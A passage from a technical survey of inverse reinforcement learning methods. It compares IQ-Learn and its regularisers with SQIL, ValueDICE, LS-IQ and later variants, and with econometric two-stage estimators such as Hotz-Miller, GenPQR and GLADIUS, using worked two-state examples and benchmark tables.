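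$$J(Q)=\langle Q-V_Q,\mu^E\rangle=\langle\log\pi_Q,\mu^E\rangle.$$

This is the log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. Without a regulariser, IQ-Learn is behavioural cloning with a softmax policy, and the transitions have no effect on the fit. Searching over all Q-functions also loses the statistical advantage of a small reward class.

### What the regulariser adds

IQ-Learn applies a concave function $g$ to the expert's rewards:

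$$J_g(Q)=\langle g(r_Q),\mu^E\rangle-\mathbb E[V_Q(s_0)].$$

The usual choice is $g(x)=x-x^2/(4\alpha)$, a squared penalty that gets weaker as $\alpha$ grows. Since the penalty depends on the implied rewards, it brings the transitions back into the fit and breaks the tie between shifted Q-functions. All the rewards below produce the expert's policy exactly:

| Q-function | L, stay | L, move | R, stay | R, move | Expert's discounted sum of squared rewards |
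|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 5 added in L | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | −3.5 | 91.5 |
| Smallest penalty | −0.64 | −0.12 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.97 |

The penalty rules out the large shift, but it doesn't recover the true reward. As $\alpha$ grows, the fit approaches the last row, which differs from the truth because another reward with the same policy has smaller squares. Kang makes the general point that the regulariser picks one of the equivalent rewards, and that nothing in the data supports that choice over another.

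A stronger penalty also changes the policy. At the solution, $g'(r)=\mu^\pi/\mu^E$, which for the squared penalty means

$$r=2\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\mu^\pi}{\mu^E}\Big).$$

If the learner matched the expert exactly, this reward would be zero everywhere. The entropy bonus prevents an exact match, so the learned reward measures how far the learner remains from the expert. With $\alpha=0.5$ in the two-state example, the fitted policy heads for R with probability about 0.65 from L and 0.64 from R, instead of 0.711.

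Different regularisers correspond to different distances between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures:

| Restriction or $g(x)$ | Distance | Reward at the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards within a fixed range | total variation | one of the two limits, depending on who visits more |
| Rewards with limited slope | Wasserstein-1 | no closed form |
| $x-x^2/(4\alpha)$ | χ² | $2\alpha(1-\mu^\pi/\mu^E)$ |
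| $\log(2-e^{-x})$ | Jensen–Shannon | $\log\tfrac12(1+\mu^E/\mu^\pi)$ |
| $-e^{-(x+1)}$ | reverse KL | $\log(\mu^E/\mu^\pi)-1$ |

On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the χ² and Jensen–Shannon versions performed about equally well, and this form of reverse KL did worse. Garg and colleagues mostly use χ².

The proof that $J_g$ is concave requires $g$ to be increasing. With the squared penalty, $g$ increases only for rewards up to $2\alpha$. The solution's rewards are always below $2\alpha$, but the learned rewards can exceed it during training.

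### The loss in practice

Estimating $V_Q(s_0)$ from the starting states alone caused overfitting. IQ-Learn instead averages $V_Q(s)-\gamma V_Q(s')$ over stored transitions, using the identity that successor feature matching also relies on. With access to the environment, an even mix of expert and learner transitions worked best. Offline, the learner uses only expert transitions, and the loss becomes

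$$-\mathbb E_E\big[Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)\big]+\frac1{4\alpha}\,\mathbb E_E\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s'))^2\big].$$

This is the cloning loss plus a penalty. Garg and colleagues point out that setting all rewards to zero in CQL, the pessimistic algorithm that Wu and colleagues used inside IRL, gives the same loss.

With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that the learner can't compute. A separate policy network then approximates the softmax, and training alternates two steps:

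1. Hold the policy fixed and improve Q on the objective, with $V^\pi$ estimated from sampled actions.
2. Hold Q fixed and move the policy towards the softmax of Q by a soft actor-critic update.

So there are still two networks, and each one's updates depend on the other. Unlike in GAIL, the policy step always has a known target, the softmax of the Q-function. The change takes fewer than 15 lines of code on top of a standard soft actor-critic implementation.

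In a small grid world, IQ-Learn found rewards very similar to those of maximum entropy IRL more than three times as fast, because it skipped the inner solve. On the MuJoCo robots, with one demonstration per task, it scored:

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
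| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

It also reached or came close to expert scores on three Atari games with 20 demonstrations each, in about 300,000 steps.

In their continuous-control experiments, Garg and colleagues went beyond the derivation by penalising squared rewards on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's. This penalty pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma V(s')$ in states the expert never visited, so an action that leads back to the expert's path gets a high value. Cloning has no such mechanism. In a 100-step toy task where half the episodes passed through a state missing from the demonstration, cloning earned a reward of about 50, while methods that used the dynamics found the optimal policy.

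### SQIL and ValueDICE

SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2020) is one of two earlier methods that also trained a Q-function without a separate reward model. It runs soft actor-critic with a reward of 1 on every expert transition and 0 on every learner transition. Once the learner matches the expert, each state-action pair gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The best response to a constant reward is to act at random, so the learner has no stable point. Garg and colleagues give a similar explanation for SQIL's numerical instability near convergence.

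ValueDICE, by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2020), minimises the reverse KL divergence and rewrites the reward as a difference of Q-values. Its loss contains the logarithm of an average of $e^{-r}$ over expert data, and estimates of that logarithm from small batches are biased. For example, if $e^{-r}$ is 1 for half the data and 9 for the rest, the correct value is $\log5\approx1.61$, but estimates from single samples average 1.10. Replacing the logarithm with the plain average of $-e^{-r}$ removes the bias and leads to the same optimal reward, $\log(\mu^E/\mu^\pi)$. ValueDICE also updates its policy adversarially, which can move the policy away from the softmax. On Half-Cheetah with one demonstration, ValueDICE started to overfit after about 100,000 updates, while IQ-Learn stayed stable.

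ValueDICE's offline gains may come from its network architecture and regularisation rather than its objective. Kang cites Ziniu Li and colleagues (2022), who attributed all of its advantage over a strong cloning baseline to those two factors. IQ-Learn's reduction to cloning is also a reason to compare any offline Q-function method with a cloned policy that has the same network and regularisation.

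### LS-IQ and its repairs

The χ² reward has an upper limit of $2\alpha$ but no lower one. With $\alpha=0.5$, a state-action pair that the learner visits 100 times as often as the expert gets a reward of $-99$. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analysed the penalty that IQ-Learn's experiments actually used, which covers both players' transitions. With equal weights and strength $c$, the reward that maximises the regularised objective is

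$$r=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\mu^E-\mu^\pi}{\mu^E+\mu^\pi},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With $c=1$, the pair above gets $-0.98$.

Completing the square shows what the Q-network is then learning. Apart from the entropy term, which does not affect the Q-update, the objective is equivalent to minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_E\big[(r_Q-\tfrac1c)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(r_Q+\tfrac1c)^2\big].$$

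Substituting the definition of $r_Q$ turns both terms into squared Bellman errors, with a fixed reward of $1/c$ for expert transitions and $-1/c$ for the learner's. With $c=1$, this is nearly SQIL, except that the learner's transitions get a reward of $-1$ instead of 0.

Fixed rewards make it easier to handle absorbing states, where an episode ends, such as after a robot falls. IQ-Learn gives these states a value of zero. If the learner's reward is $-1$ per step and the discount is 0.99, continuing can have a value as low as $-100$, so falling over can have the higher value. LS-IQ values an absorbing state as if its reward continued forever, which gives $-100$ for the learner and $+100$ for the expert. In a toy task where one region ended the episode, the IQ-Learn version kept failing to reach the goal, while LS-IQ solved the task.

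LS-IQ also clips Q-targets to the range that the fixed rewards allow, and sets the target for every expert transition to the top of that range. Fixing the expert targets significantly improved performance, but Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the objective towards expert data and has only an intuitive justification. It also discards information about the reward. The two-state expert takes each action in each state some of the time, so all four Q-values would get the same expert target, and only the learner's data could make them differ. LS-IQ is therefore better suited to imitation than to reward recovery.

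With the penalty on the learner's data, the softmax of Q is no longer the exact best policy. A further network can correct for this, but it made little difference in the experiments. Overall, LS-IQ matched or beat IQ-Learn, SQIL and GAIL on six simulated robots. *RAPID* (2025) has since used LS-IQ, including its treatment of absorbing states and its clipping, to train a camera-based drone navigation policy.

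### Later comparisons and adaptive targets

Later results differ on which version is best. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, ran the official implementations on four MuJoCo tasks and found that IQ-Learn was the only competitive baseline, ahead of LS-IQ. On Humanoid, neither reached expert level with three or ten demonstrations, although the original IQ-Learn paper reports 98% of the expert's return from a single demonstration. In Diwan and colleagues' experiments with trust region IRL, LS-IQ scored below GAIL. Published scores for these methods evidently depend on the implementation, so a user should expect to retune the methods.

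RIZE replaces LS-IQ's fixed rewards with two adjustable targets, one for expert transitions and one for the learner's. Each target moves towards the current average of the implied rewards in its group. RIZE also uses a distributional Q-network, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only their mean. RIZE reached expert level on Humanoid with three demonstrations, but the plot for that result includes only the best quarter of episode returns. On Ant, performance declined over time when only one of the two targets was adaptive.

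The adaptive targets weaken the guarantee that LS-IQ had gained. Karimi and Ebadzadeh prove that the rewards stay close to the targets, but the targets move with the rewards. While the expert and the learner visit different states, the objective keeps pushing their rewards, and therefore their targets, apart. The gap stops growing only when the learner starts to visit the expert's states.

### A world model without a reward network

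*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) combines IQ-Learn's loss with a learned dynamics model that predicts a compressed version of the next state. Its method, IQ-MPC, computes a reward from the Q-values for each imagined step and plans three steps ahead with MPPI. It needs no reward network, unlike SAILOR and other adversarial methods that plan in a learned model.

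On three tasks with a simulated muscle-driven hand, each with 100 demonstrations, the success rates were:

| Task | IQ-Learn | HyPE | IQ-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a key | 72% | 55% | 87% |
| Holding an object | 0% | 13% | 96% |
| Twirling a pen | 0% | 0% | 73% |

Training took longer than with model-free methods, and the Q-loss still needed extra regularization. On some tasks, the Q-network became too good at distinguishing the expert from the learner, and the policy stopped improving. A penalty on steep changes in Q raised success at picking up a cube from 51% to 79%. In a walking task, weakening the squared penalty made the Q-values grow and training unstable. The discriminator problem seen in GAIL can therefore return when neural networks replace the exact softmax.

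### Theory that keeps two players

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, give a guarantee for learning from a log, using an objective closely related to IQ-Learn's. They start from an exact formula for the return the learner loses to the expert:

$$\big\langle Q^\pi(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}[Q^\pi(s,a')],\;\mu^E\big\rangle,$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the learner's true Q-function. Since nobody knows $Q^\pi$, they take the maximum over all candidate Q-functions, which gives an upper limit on the loss. The result is IQ-Learn's objective with the entropy bonus and the regulariser removed.

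IQ-Learn's shortcut fails on this version. The best policy for a given Q now always takes the action with the highest value, so the remaining problem is to maximise $\langle Q-\max_aQ,\mu^E\rangle$ over Q. This quantity is never positive, so setting Q to zero everywhere maximises it. But every action then has the same value, so Q does not determine a policy.

Their algorithm, SPOIL, therefore alternates. The critic picks the Q-function that best separates the expert's actions from the current policy's. The policy then multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales. After many rounds, SPOIL returns one of its policies at random. If every policy's Q-function is linear in $d$ known features, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's average reward per step with on the order of

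$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

expert samples. For general Q-functions, the number grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$. The proof doesn't assume that the expert's policy belongs to any particular class, which guarantees for cloning usually do. But the bound is far too cautious to use for planning. The two-state example needs at most four features, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would call for about four million samples, ignoring constants. A neural-network version outperformed cloning on standard benchmarks and was competitive with the best existing methods.

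Theoretical guarantees for these methods look better with a regulariser. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses the curvature of a reward penalty to prove that error can fall in inverse proportion to the number of samples, even for experts whose policies are stochastic. The guarantee applies to the regularised objective, not to the gap in true return.

### Does Q mix the dynamics into the reward?

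IQ-Learn does not store a reward separately from the environment it learned in. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents simple transfer. In the last row of the two-state table, where "stay" and "move" swap their effects, an agent with the recovered reward heads for R with probability 0.46, compared with 0.711 for the true reward and 0.289 for the log-probability reward.

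The earlier remedies for reward ambiguity also apply here: a state-only reward, or a known reward for one anchor action per state. Garg and colleagues propose a state-only variant that replaces the expert's actions in the loss with the learner's, so it can learn from demonstrations without recorded actions. On Hopper, it scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten. But Al-Hafez and colleagues found that it did not perform well on standard benchmarks, and they had more success with a network that predicts the missing actions.

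High correlations with the true reward are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. Garg and colleagues report 0.99 on Hopper, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, but these figures compare totals over whole episodes. State-only shifts mostly cancel in such totals. Hopper episodes also end when the robot falls, so almost any positive reward per step would correlate with the true return. Li and colleagues compared IQ-Learn's decoded rewards with the true ones on four other tasks and found lower correlations for it:

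| Task | IQ-Learn | IQ-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Walker Run | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Quadruped Run | 0.88 | 0.93 |

A learned reward can have a low correlation with the true reward and still fit behaviour well. In the two-state example, the reward with the smallest penalty reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but its step-by-step correlation with the true reward is only 0.65.

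### Does reading off the reward need a transition model?

The formula for $r_Q$ averages over next states, so computing it exactly requires the transition probabilities. If the dynamics are deterministic, the observed next state is enough. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses this in chip design, where placing a component has a known result, and computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

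With random dynamics, this expression gives a different reward for each possible next state. The average of these rewards is correct, but the penalty uses their squares, which are too large on average. Suppose an action has a true reward of zero and leads with equal probability to two states whose values differ by 10. At a discount of 0.9, the sampled reward is either 4.5 or −4.5, so the penalty uses a squared reward of 20.25 instead of zero. Kang calls this the double-sampling problem. In IQ-Learn, it pushes the values of possible next states together, which distorts the fit even with unlimited data.

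A second network can fix this without a full transition model. It learns to predict $V(s')$ from $s$ and $a$ by ordinary regression on the logged transitions, and subtracting $\gamma$ times its prediction from $Q(s,a)$ gives the reward. Kang uses such a network both to correct the squared error and to compute the reward. The network is reliable only for states and actions that the log covers, but the same is true of a transition model estimated from that log.

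Needing a transition model is therefore a practical inconvenience, but the mixing of dynamics and reward is a reason to choose another method when the reward has to transfer. Neither matters much for imitation in a fixed environment. With discrete actions, IQ-Learn removes the inner problem exactly and leaves one network to train, so it is a good first method to try after cloning. With continuous actions, it makes training more stable but not completely stable, so the size of the Q-values and the gap between their averages on expert and learner data are worth monitoring. If either keeps growing, the natural next step is a stronger reward penalty or LS-IQ's clipping.

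## Estimating the expert's choice probabilities first and solving for the reward afterwards

Without its regulariser, IQ-Learn fits only the expert's action probabilities. The regulariser selects one of the many rewards that would produce them. A user can also do these two steps separately, first estimating the probabilities by ordinary classification, then adding an explicit assumption about the reward and solving once for the reward consistent with both. Economists developed this approach to avoid Rust's nested algorithm, and it carries over to IRL because both fields use the same model. The temperature is 1 throughout this section.

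### Why random shocks and an entropy bonus give the same model

In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the agent sees a private shock $\varepsilon_a$ for each action and takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$. The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and they follow a Gumbel distribution, $F(x)=\exp(-e^{-x})$. Kang derives what this implies. The probability that no action's total exceeds $x$ is

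$$\prod_a\exp\!\big(-e^{Q(s,a)-x}\big)=\exp\!\big(-e^{V(s)-x}\big),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_ae^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The highest total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by the log-sum-exp of the Q-values. A similar calculation shows that action $a$ has the highest total with probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. These two results give the soft Bellman equation and its policy, provided the shocks have mean zero. Standard Gumbel shocks have mean 0.577, which would raise every Q-value in the two-state example by 5.19 but leave the policy unchanged.

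The shocks also explain the entropy bonus. The agent chooses an unattractive action only when that action's shock is large, so the average shock of a chosen action is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In the two-state example, the average shock is 0.34 when the agent heads for R and 1.24 when it does not. Weighted by the probabilities 0.711 and 0.289, these average 0.60, which is the entropy of the choice. We therefore can't tell from recorded behaviour whether the expert had private reasons for an odd choice or acted at random.

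### From choice probabilities to rewards

Taking logarithms of the policy gives the inversion that Hotz and Miller published in 1993:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

Choice probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not the overall level $V(s)$. Magnac and Thesmar's condition from 2002 supplies the level. It requires every state to have an anchor action $a_s$ whose reward the analyst knows, such as doing nothing. Substituting $Q(s,a_s)=V(s)+\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ into the Bellman equation for the anchor gives

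$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big].$$

This equation is linear, with one unknown per state, so solving it once replaces the whole sequence of inner problems. The other rewards follow from $r(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$.

In the two-state example, let "stay" be the anchor, with its true rewards of 0 in L and 1 in R. The equation gives $V(L)=1.24/0.1\approx12.41$ and $V(R)=1.34/0.1\approx13.41$, which correctly gives rewards for moving of 0 from L and 1 from R. If the analyst wrongly sets the reward for staying to 0 in both states, $V(R)$ falls to 3.41. The rewards for moving then become +9 from L and −9 from R, but the resulting reward function still produces exactly the expert's policy.

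The mistake is harmless for comparing policies in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the dynamics and the discount stay the same. Starting in R, an agent that always heads for R collects 10 under the true reward, and one that flips a coin collects 5.5. Under the wrong reward they collect 0 and −4.5, so the difference is 4.5 in both cases. But if "stay" and "move" swap their effects, an agent with the wrong reward settles in L, where it collects 9 at every step. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict what behaviour the model can fit, but a user who plans to change the environment has to treat it as a factual assumption about what the expert wants.

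### The burden moves from computation to estimation

The linear equation magnifies errors in the choice probabilities. Suppose we estimate the expert's probability of staying in L as 0.25 when it is 0.289. With the correct anchor rewards, the estimated reward for moving from L is then 1.5 instead of 0, and the estimate for moving from R is −0.3 instead of 1. An error of this size is likely with 100 visits to L. If the expert takes an action only 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 visits contain no example of it. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

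In Rust's bus data, engine replacement is a convenient anchor because it resets the mileage. Every bus therefore has the same future after a replacement, which makes the linear equation very easy to solve. But replacements are rare, and Zurcher never replaced a low-mileage engine, so the records contain no direct estimate of the replacement probability for such engines, and the inversion cannot recover their running costs. Rust filled this gap by assuming a simple formula for how costs rise with mileage.

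Solving the equation also requires a transition model. Hotz and Miller's method can approximate the expected future by simulating forward from each state, always taking the anchor action. This avoids a large dynamic program, but the simulation still needs the model. Kang notes that the error of a nonparametric model shrinks only as $N^{-c/d}$ for $N$ observations in $d$ dimensions, where $c$ depends on how smooth the dynamics are. With $c=1$ and six dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

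### Nested pseudo-likelihood

When the reward has only a few parameters, the estimated policy can stand in for the agent's future behaviour without determining the reward directly. Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood method (2002) does this in four steps:

1. Estimate a policy $\tilde\pi$ from the observed choice frequencies.
2. For each state-action pair, compute the expected discounted number of later visits to every state under $\tilde\pi$.
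3. Use these visits to compute $Q_\theta^{\tilde\pi}$, the soft value of taking an action now and following $\tilde\pi$ afterwards. Fit $\theta$ by maximising the likelihood of the softmax of $Q_\theta^{\tilde\pi}$.
4. Replace $\tilde\pi$ with the fitted policy and return to step 2.

The second step takes a lot of computation but runs only once per pass, so the many gradient steps in step 3 need only matrix multiplications. A single pass is Hotz and Miller's estimator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that both methods maximise the same form of likelihood as maximum causal entropy IRL and Rust's algorithm. The methods differ only in the policy they assume after the first action. The paper cites Aguirregabiria and Mira's findings that fewer than 10 passes are enough, and that the result converges to the nested estimate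 if the first policy is close enough to optimal.

A slightly wrong first policy does little harm here. The soft-optimal policy maximises the soft value, so a small deviation from it changes the values only in proportion to the square of the deviation. If the expert heads for R from L with frequency 0.75, the same sampling error as before, and the data contain equally many choices from each state, one pass gives $\theta=1.11$, the same as the full nested algorithm. The inversion turned this sampling error into reward errors of 1.5 and 1.3.

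Sanghvi and colleagues measured these training times in seconds:

| Environment | Maximum causal entropy IRL | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 256 states | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 4,096 states | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

The speed-ups range from 7 to 103 times across all settings. The paper describes the nested baseline's inner solve as plain fixed-point iteration, without Rust's Newton steps, so a better baseline might narrow the gap. The faster methods also need more memory. With 4,096 states, the table of future visits has 16.8 million entries for each action.

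Both two-stage methods matched the nested method when demonstrations were plentiful. With few demonstrations, the result depended on the features. In a grid world whose three features marked paths, obstacles and the goal, the nested method, maximum causal entropy IRL, did well with few trajectories, while both two-stage methods did poorly. The nested method needs only the expert's average features, which can be estimated from a few trajectories, but the two-stage methods need choice probabilities in every state. In MountainCar, where every state had its own feature, all the methods needed about 400 trajectories.

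### Classification and a few regressions

GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, replaces the transition model with regression. It also generalises the anchor condition. The user chooses weights $\mu(a\mid s)$ that sum to one over the actions and specifies the weighted average reward in each state, $\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, while equal weights fix the average reward. The steps are:

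1. Train a classifier to estimate $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$.
2. Estimate the Q-function of an agent that follows $\mu$ and receives the reward $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$. To do so, repeatedly regress $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$ on $(s,a)$, using the previous round's $Q$ in the target.
3. Set $\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')+g(s)$.

With the correct anchor in the two-state example, the second step gives Q-values of −12.41 and −13.41 for staying, which are the negatives of the state values. The third step then returns the true rewards. The user can try a different normalisation by repeating only the last two steps.

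Because each regression has a fixed target, noise in the next state adds the same amount to every candidate's squared error. This avoids the double-sampling problem, but the repeated regressions can still diverge. In an example from Kang's notes, the first of two states leads to the second, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, and the value estimate is a coefficient in the first state and twice that coefficient in the second. The correct coefficient is zero, but with a discount of 0.99 and 99% of the data from the first state, each regression multiplies any nonzero coefficient by 1.94. GenPQR's theory excludes such cases by assuming that the data cover the states $\mu$ leads to, and by adding an error term for any Bellman updates the regression class can't represent.

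#### How first-stage error spreads

Let $e_\pi$ be the root-mean-square error in the log-probabilities and $e_Q$ the error from the second step. The reward error is at most

$$\sqrt C\left[e_Q+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)e_\pi\right],$$

where $C$ is the largest value of $\mu/\pi$, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is $C$ multiplied by factors for how well the data cover the relevant states. Even if those factors equal 1, a discount of 0.9 multiplies $e_\pi$ by 19 when the expert takes the anchor half the time, and by 910 when the expert takes it 1% of the time. Other rare actions matter too, because a classifier's average loss hardly registers errors in the logarithms of small probabilities. In practice, users can stop estimated probabilities from falling below a floor. But a floor of 0.01 for an action with a true probability of 0.001 puts an error of 2.3 into its log-probability.

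The experiments used a simulated problem with five-dimensional states and compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns the anchor's values only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor. With five actions, the mean squared reward errors were:

| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
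| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A share of 16% is not rare when there are five actions. A test with 40 actions was harder because the anchor appeared in only about 3% of transitions. DeepPQR's error rose above 4 in that test, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR learns from every transition, so its advantage depends on the network generalising from common actions to the anchor.

A better first stage helped. In another test, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 with a behaviourally cloned policy and 0.63 with a policy from AIRL. In a third test, with 20 actions, a separate dataset of states and outcomes supplied the average reward in each state. The error was 0.21, and more than half of it came from estimating the choice probabilities and average rewards, since it fell to 0.10 when the method received the true values of both.

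### GLADIUS and the double-sampling correction

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, fit the choice probabilities and the anchor equation together. Their method, GLADIUS, looks for the Q-function that minimises

$$\mathbb E_E\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}\big(r(s,a_s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')]-Q(s,a_s)\big)^2\Big].$$

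The first term is the cloning loss, which determines the differences between actions. The second is the squared Bellman error at the anchor, which determines the level in each state. Neither term contains an unknown reward, so there is no inner reinforcement learning problem to solve.

The double-sampling problem arises here too, and it adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V_Q(s')$ to the squared error. This variance is the smallest squared error that any prediction of $V_Q(s')$ from $s$ and $a$ can achieve. GLADIUS therefore trains a second network $\zeta(s,a)$ to predict $V_Q(s')$ and subtracts $\gamma^2(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2$. In the earlier example, where sampling turned a true error of zero into 20.25, a correct $\zeta$ removes the entire 20.25.

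The algorithm alternates gradient steps on $\zeta$ and $Q$, then computes every reward as $Q-\gamma\zeta$. If $\zeta$ lags behind $Q$ by 2 and the discount is 0.9, the correction subtracts 3.24 too much, so the algorithm underestimates the Bellman error. The $\zeta$ network therefore has to keep up with the $Q$ network, much as the policy has to keep up with the reward in ML-IRL.

GLADIUS needs no transition model, but it still depends heavily on the anchor. If the expert takes the anchor 1% of the time, only 100 of 10,000 transitions determine the levels for all states. A softmax expert takes every action with positive probability, which is enough for Kang and colleagues' identification theorem, but a small dataset can still contain too few anchor actions to estimate the levels well. In simulations of the bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large state space, GLADIUS matched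 or outperformed existing methods.

### Using the cloned policy as a reward

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson and colleagues (2023) use a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ and a prior policy $\pi_0$ to define the reward as $\log(\hat\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s))$, then refine the clone by reinforcement learning. With a uniform prior, this is the log-probability reward plus a constant. The clone is already optimal for this reward, so the learner starts with a consistent policy and Q-function, but the reward will not transfer if the controls change.

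Errors in the first stage carry over to this reward without being multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, because there is no value equation to solve. Rare actions are still a problem. With five actions and a uniform prior, an action with a probability of 0.1% under the clone gets a reward of −5.3, whether the expert avoided it or it is missing from the log by chance.

### Loop-free IRL from diffusion policies

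With continuous actions, gradients can play the role of differences between Q-values. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and $V$ does not depend on the action,

$$\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, estimate the left-hand side with a diffusion policy. This is a cloned policy that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an action remains. Their method, LFIRL, has three stages, and each one freezes the networks from the stage before:

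1. Train a Q-network to match the diffusion policy's gradients and to score expert actions above slightly perturbed ones. Then train a value network so that $e^{Q-V}$ averages 1 over actions from a reference policy, such as a uniform one. This makes $V$ the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, up to a constant.
2. Find the offset $b(s)$ that the gradients leave open. The offset minimises the squared implied rewards, $Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma(V(s')+b(s'))$, and sets the value to zero in states where an episode has ended. Then refit the value network.
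3. Train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

The second stage uses a preference for small rewards in place of an anchor, but this preference provides no information about what the expert wants. Without further penalties, the second stage would give the same wrong reward on the two-state expert's data that IQ-Learn approaches as its penalty weakens. When outcomes are random, squaring the sampled rewards also brings back the double-sampling problem, which LFIRL does not correct.

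The first stage also has a weakness. The diffusion policy estimates gradients for noisy actions, and these match the expert's gradients only as the noise disappears, but LFIRL trains on all noise levels. If the expert's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient is about 50 times too small at the level that weights the action and standard normal noise equally. The Q-network can therefore underestimate how strongly the expert prefers its actions.

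Rarely chosen actions matter in continuous spaces too. The demonstrations provide little information about actions far from the expert's, yet the value network averages $e^Q$ over the whole range of the reference policy. If $Q$ is too high in an unfamiliar region, it inflates $V$, and the error passes into the offset and the reward because no later stage corrects it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with another generative model, the recovered rewards were worse, which they suggest was due to less accurate gradients. Performance also fell when they used half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

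LFIRL was the fastest method on all six tasks. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, it took 0.43 hours on the smallest maze, compared with 1.38 for the fastest baseline, and 1.80 hours on the largest maze, compared with 3.05. Chen and colleagues report a typical speed-up of 2 to 3 times, though their timings give ratios from 1.7 to 3.2. They gave every method the same amount of data instead of timing how long each took to reach a given quality. LFIRL's rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

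The method also requires collecting trajectories from the reference policy, in addition to the demonstrations. It returns only a reward, so a user who wants a policy for that reward still has to solve one full reinforcement learning problem afterwards.

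## How many samples and how much computation theory says are needed

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so two IRL methods can return different rewards and both be correct, which makes it hard to say how much data IRL needs. Theorists have mostly avoided this problem by trying to learn the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the behaviour. Most of their results assume $S$ states, $A$ actions, tasks of $T$ steps, and an optimal expert without an entropy bonus.

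### The whole feasible set as the target

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, gave an explicit formula for the set in discounted problems, and later papers adapted it to tasks with a fixed number of steps. A reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

$$r_t(s,a)=V_t(s)-\mathbb E_{s'}[V_{t+1}(s')]-c_t(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi^E_t(a\mid s)=0\},$$

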